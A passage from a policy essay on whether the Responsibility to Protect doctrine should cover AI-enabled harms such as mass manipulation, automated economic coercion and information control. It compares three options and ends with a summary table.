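Jarvis provides some evidence for this, because states have in effect already widened the prevention side of R2P. He examined statements in the General Assembly from 2009 to 2024, concentrating on Brazil and China. States referred to prevention 78 times in the three plenary meetings on R2P in 2009 and 197 times in the three held in 2023. They increasingly connected R2P with development, poverty reduction and humanitarian aid. China, for example, responded to atrocities in Myanmar by prioritizing economic development in Rakhine State,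 where most of the violence against the Rohingya took place. Jarvis concludes that states can keep praising R2P while gradually removing what made it distinctive.

Counting references cannot prove that this shift caused weaker responses to killing. Jarvis also blames the aftermath of Libya, the influence of rising powers and declining Western support, any of which could have reduced action without a change of emphasis. Vetoes in the Security Council also blocked action on Syria, even though the killings there clearly fell within R2P. The veto is a problem for supporters of widening too, because a government that censors or starves its people may have the same protectors on the Council as one that shoots them. Thakur acknowledges both that R2P "remains so narrow" that it leaves out many problems and that it is subject to the veto, and widening it would solve only the first difficulty.

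### Keeping the four crimes and treating AI as a risk factor

R2P organisations followed this approach in 2026, in ways that do not require states to agree on a new list of harms. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect now includes digital technology in its country monitoring and wants governments to consider atrocity prevention when they write rules for technology. In September 2026 it held a discussion of AI and atrocity prevention with a UN human rights office team and the UN missions of Luxembourg, Estonia, South Korea, Spain and Switzerland.

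Governments could also act earlier on the crimes already listed. In *Atrocities do not begin with killing*, the British barrister Kennedy argues that atrocities can develop in peacetime through surveillance, imprisonment and organised persecution. She chairs a group that reviewed Britain's warning system in October 2026 and found it too closely tied to analysing armed conflict. She wants Britain to publish its criteria for assessing a country, set clear triggers for updating each assessment, and make one minister responsible. An analyst who looked for persecution as well as war would be more likely to notice a government building a database of one minority's phones and bank accounts.

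States may soon strengthen the law behind this approach through a convention on crimes against humanity, which they plan to negotiate at UN conferences in 2028 and 2029. The draft would oblige each party to prevent these crimes, including persecution, much as the Genocide Convention does for genocide. Such a treaty could do more for a minority facing a targeted cut-off than a political promise to prevent economic coercion.

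The weakness of limiting R2P to the four crimes is that it excludes unrelated harms, however severe. A version of the objection to calling climate change a threat multiplier also applies here. If officials look at AI only as a possible cause of atrocities, they may neglect people wrongly cut off from benefits in a peaceful country, because no massacre is likely to follow.

### Widening prevention but not coercive action

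States could instead extend only R2P's first two pillars to severe nonviolent harms. The first pillar is each state's duty to protect its own people, and the second is outside help in meeting that duty. Collective action under the third pillar would still apply only to the four crimes. In his July 2009 speech to the General Assembly, *Upcoming Debate on Responsibility to Protect Not About History*, Ban saw states converging on the first two pillars but still disagreeing about the third. An extension limited to prevention would therefore build on the part of R2P that governments support most.

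Widening the responsibility to protect could be useful where a government wants help. A ministry that discovers its fraud software is rejecting valid claims might ask UN experts to examine the model and suggest a way to restore payments. But the ministry can already ask for that help, and no new commitment would oblige a hostile government to accept it. Some governments might also request "prevention" assistance to obtain monitoring tools and use them against critics, so any assistance would need to exclude such tools.

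Jarvis's findings are a strong argument against this option, which would formally approve the drift that he thinks has weakened R2P. The pillars would also be difficult to keep separate. Once a UN report had found that a government was failing to protect its people from manipulation, other states could ask why R2P allowed no stronger response. Governments that fear intervention would foresee this and might refuse the extension.

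### Writing a separate duty

A separate agreement would avoid most of R2P's political problems, because nobody would associate it with military intervention. States could write it as a duty of due diligence. Each state would have to supervise developers and suppliers under its control, warn other countries about serious dangers, preserve evidence, and help stop systems that cut off or deceive people on a large scale.

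The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a step in this direction. It opened for signature in 2024, including to some countries outside Europe, and requires parties to protect human rights and democratic processes throughout the life of an AI system. But parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and governments often describe surveillance and censorship as such activities. The convention also gives parties considerable freedom in how they deal with risks from private companies. A new duty would help the victims of information control only if states accepted a narrower national security exemption.

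A duty limited to AI would miss many important cases. Officials did not need AI to list living immigrants as dead, turn depositors' health codes red or disconnect Iran. A government could avoid the duty by using a simple list, or its lawyers could argue for years over whether a program counts as AI. States would do better to base the duty on the harm, such as a loss of essential income or communications that affects a large population and is deliberate or continuing, whatever technology is involved. They could add AI-specific rules for developers on testing, records and incident reports.

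A duty defined by harm is the most promising way to fill the gap for economic coercion and communications blackouts, though negotiations would be slow and the countries with the most powerful AI companies might not join. It can exist alongside an R2P that keeps the four crimes and treats AI as a risk factor. Extending prevention is less attractive because it would put the existing commitment at risk for help that governments can mostly provide already.

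| Way forward | Mass manipulation | Automated economic coercion | Information control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the four crimes and treat AI as a risk factor | Earlier warnings about campaigns that could lead to atrocities; nothing new for elections | Earlier attention to cut-offs aimed at a group; nothing new for random errors | Shutdowns and surveillance prompt a closer look at the risk of atrocities; nothing new for filtering without such a risk |
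| Widen prevention but not coercive action | Help with election security and public information, with a danger of encouraging censorship | Help to repair benefit systems, if the government agrees | Help to keep networks open, but little effect on a government that wants them closed |
| Write a separate duty, defined by harm | Duties to investigate and share evidence of covert campaigns, if states can agree on a narrow definition | Duties to restore essential payments and to stop suppliers from assisting a deliberate cut-off | Duties to keep emergency communications working and to control exports of surveillance tools |
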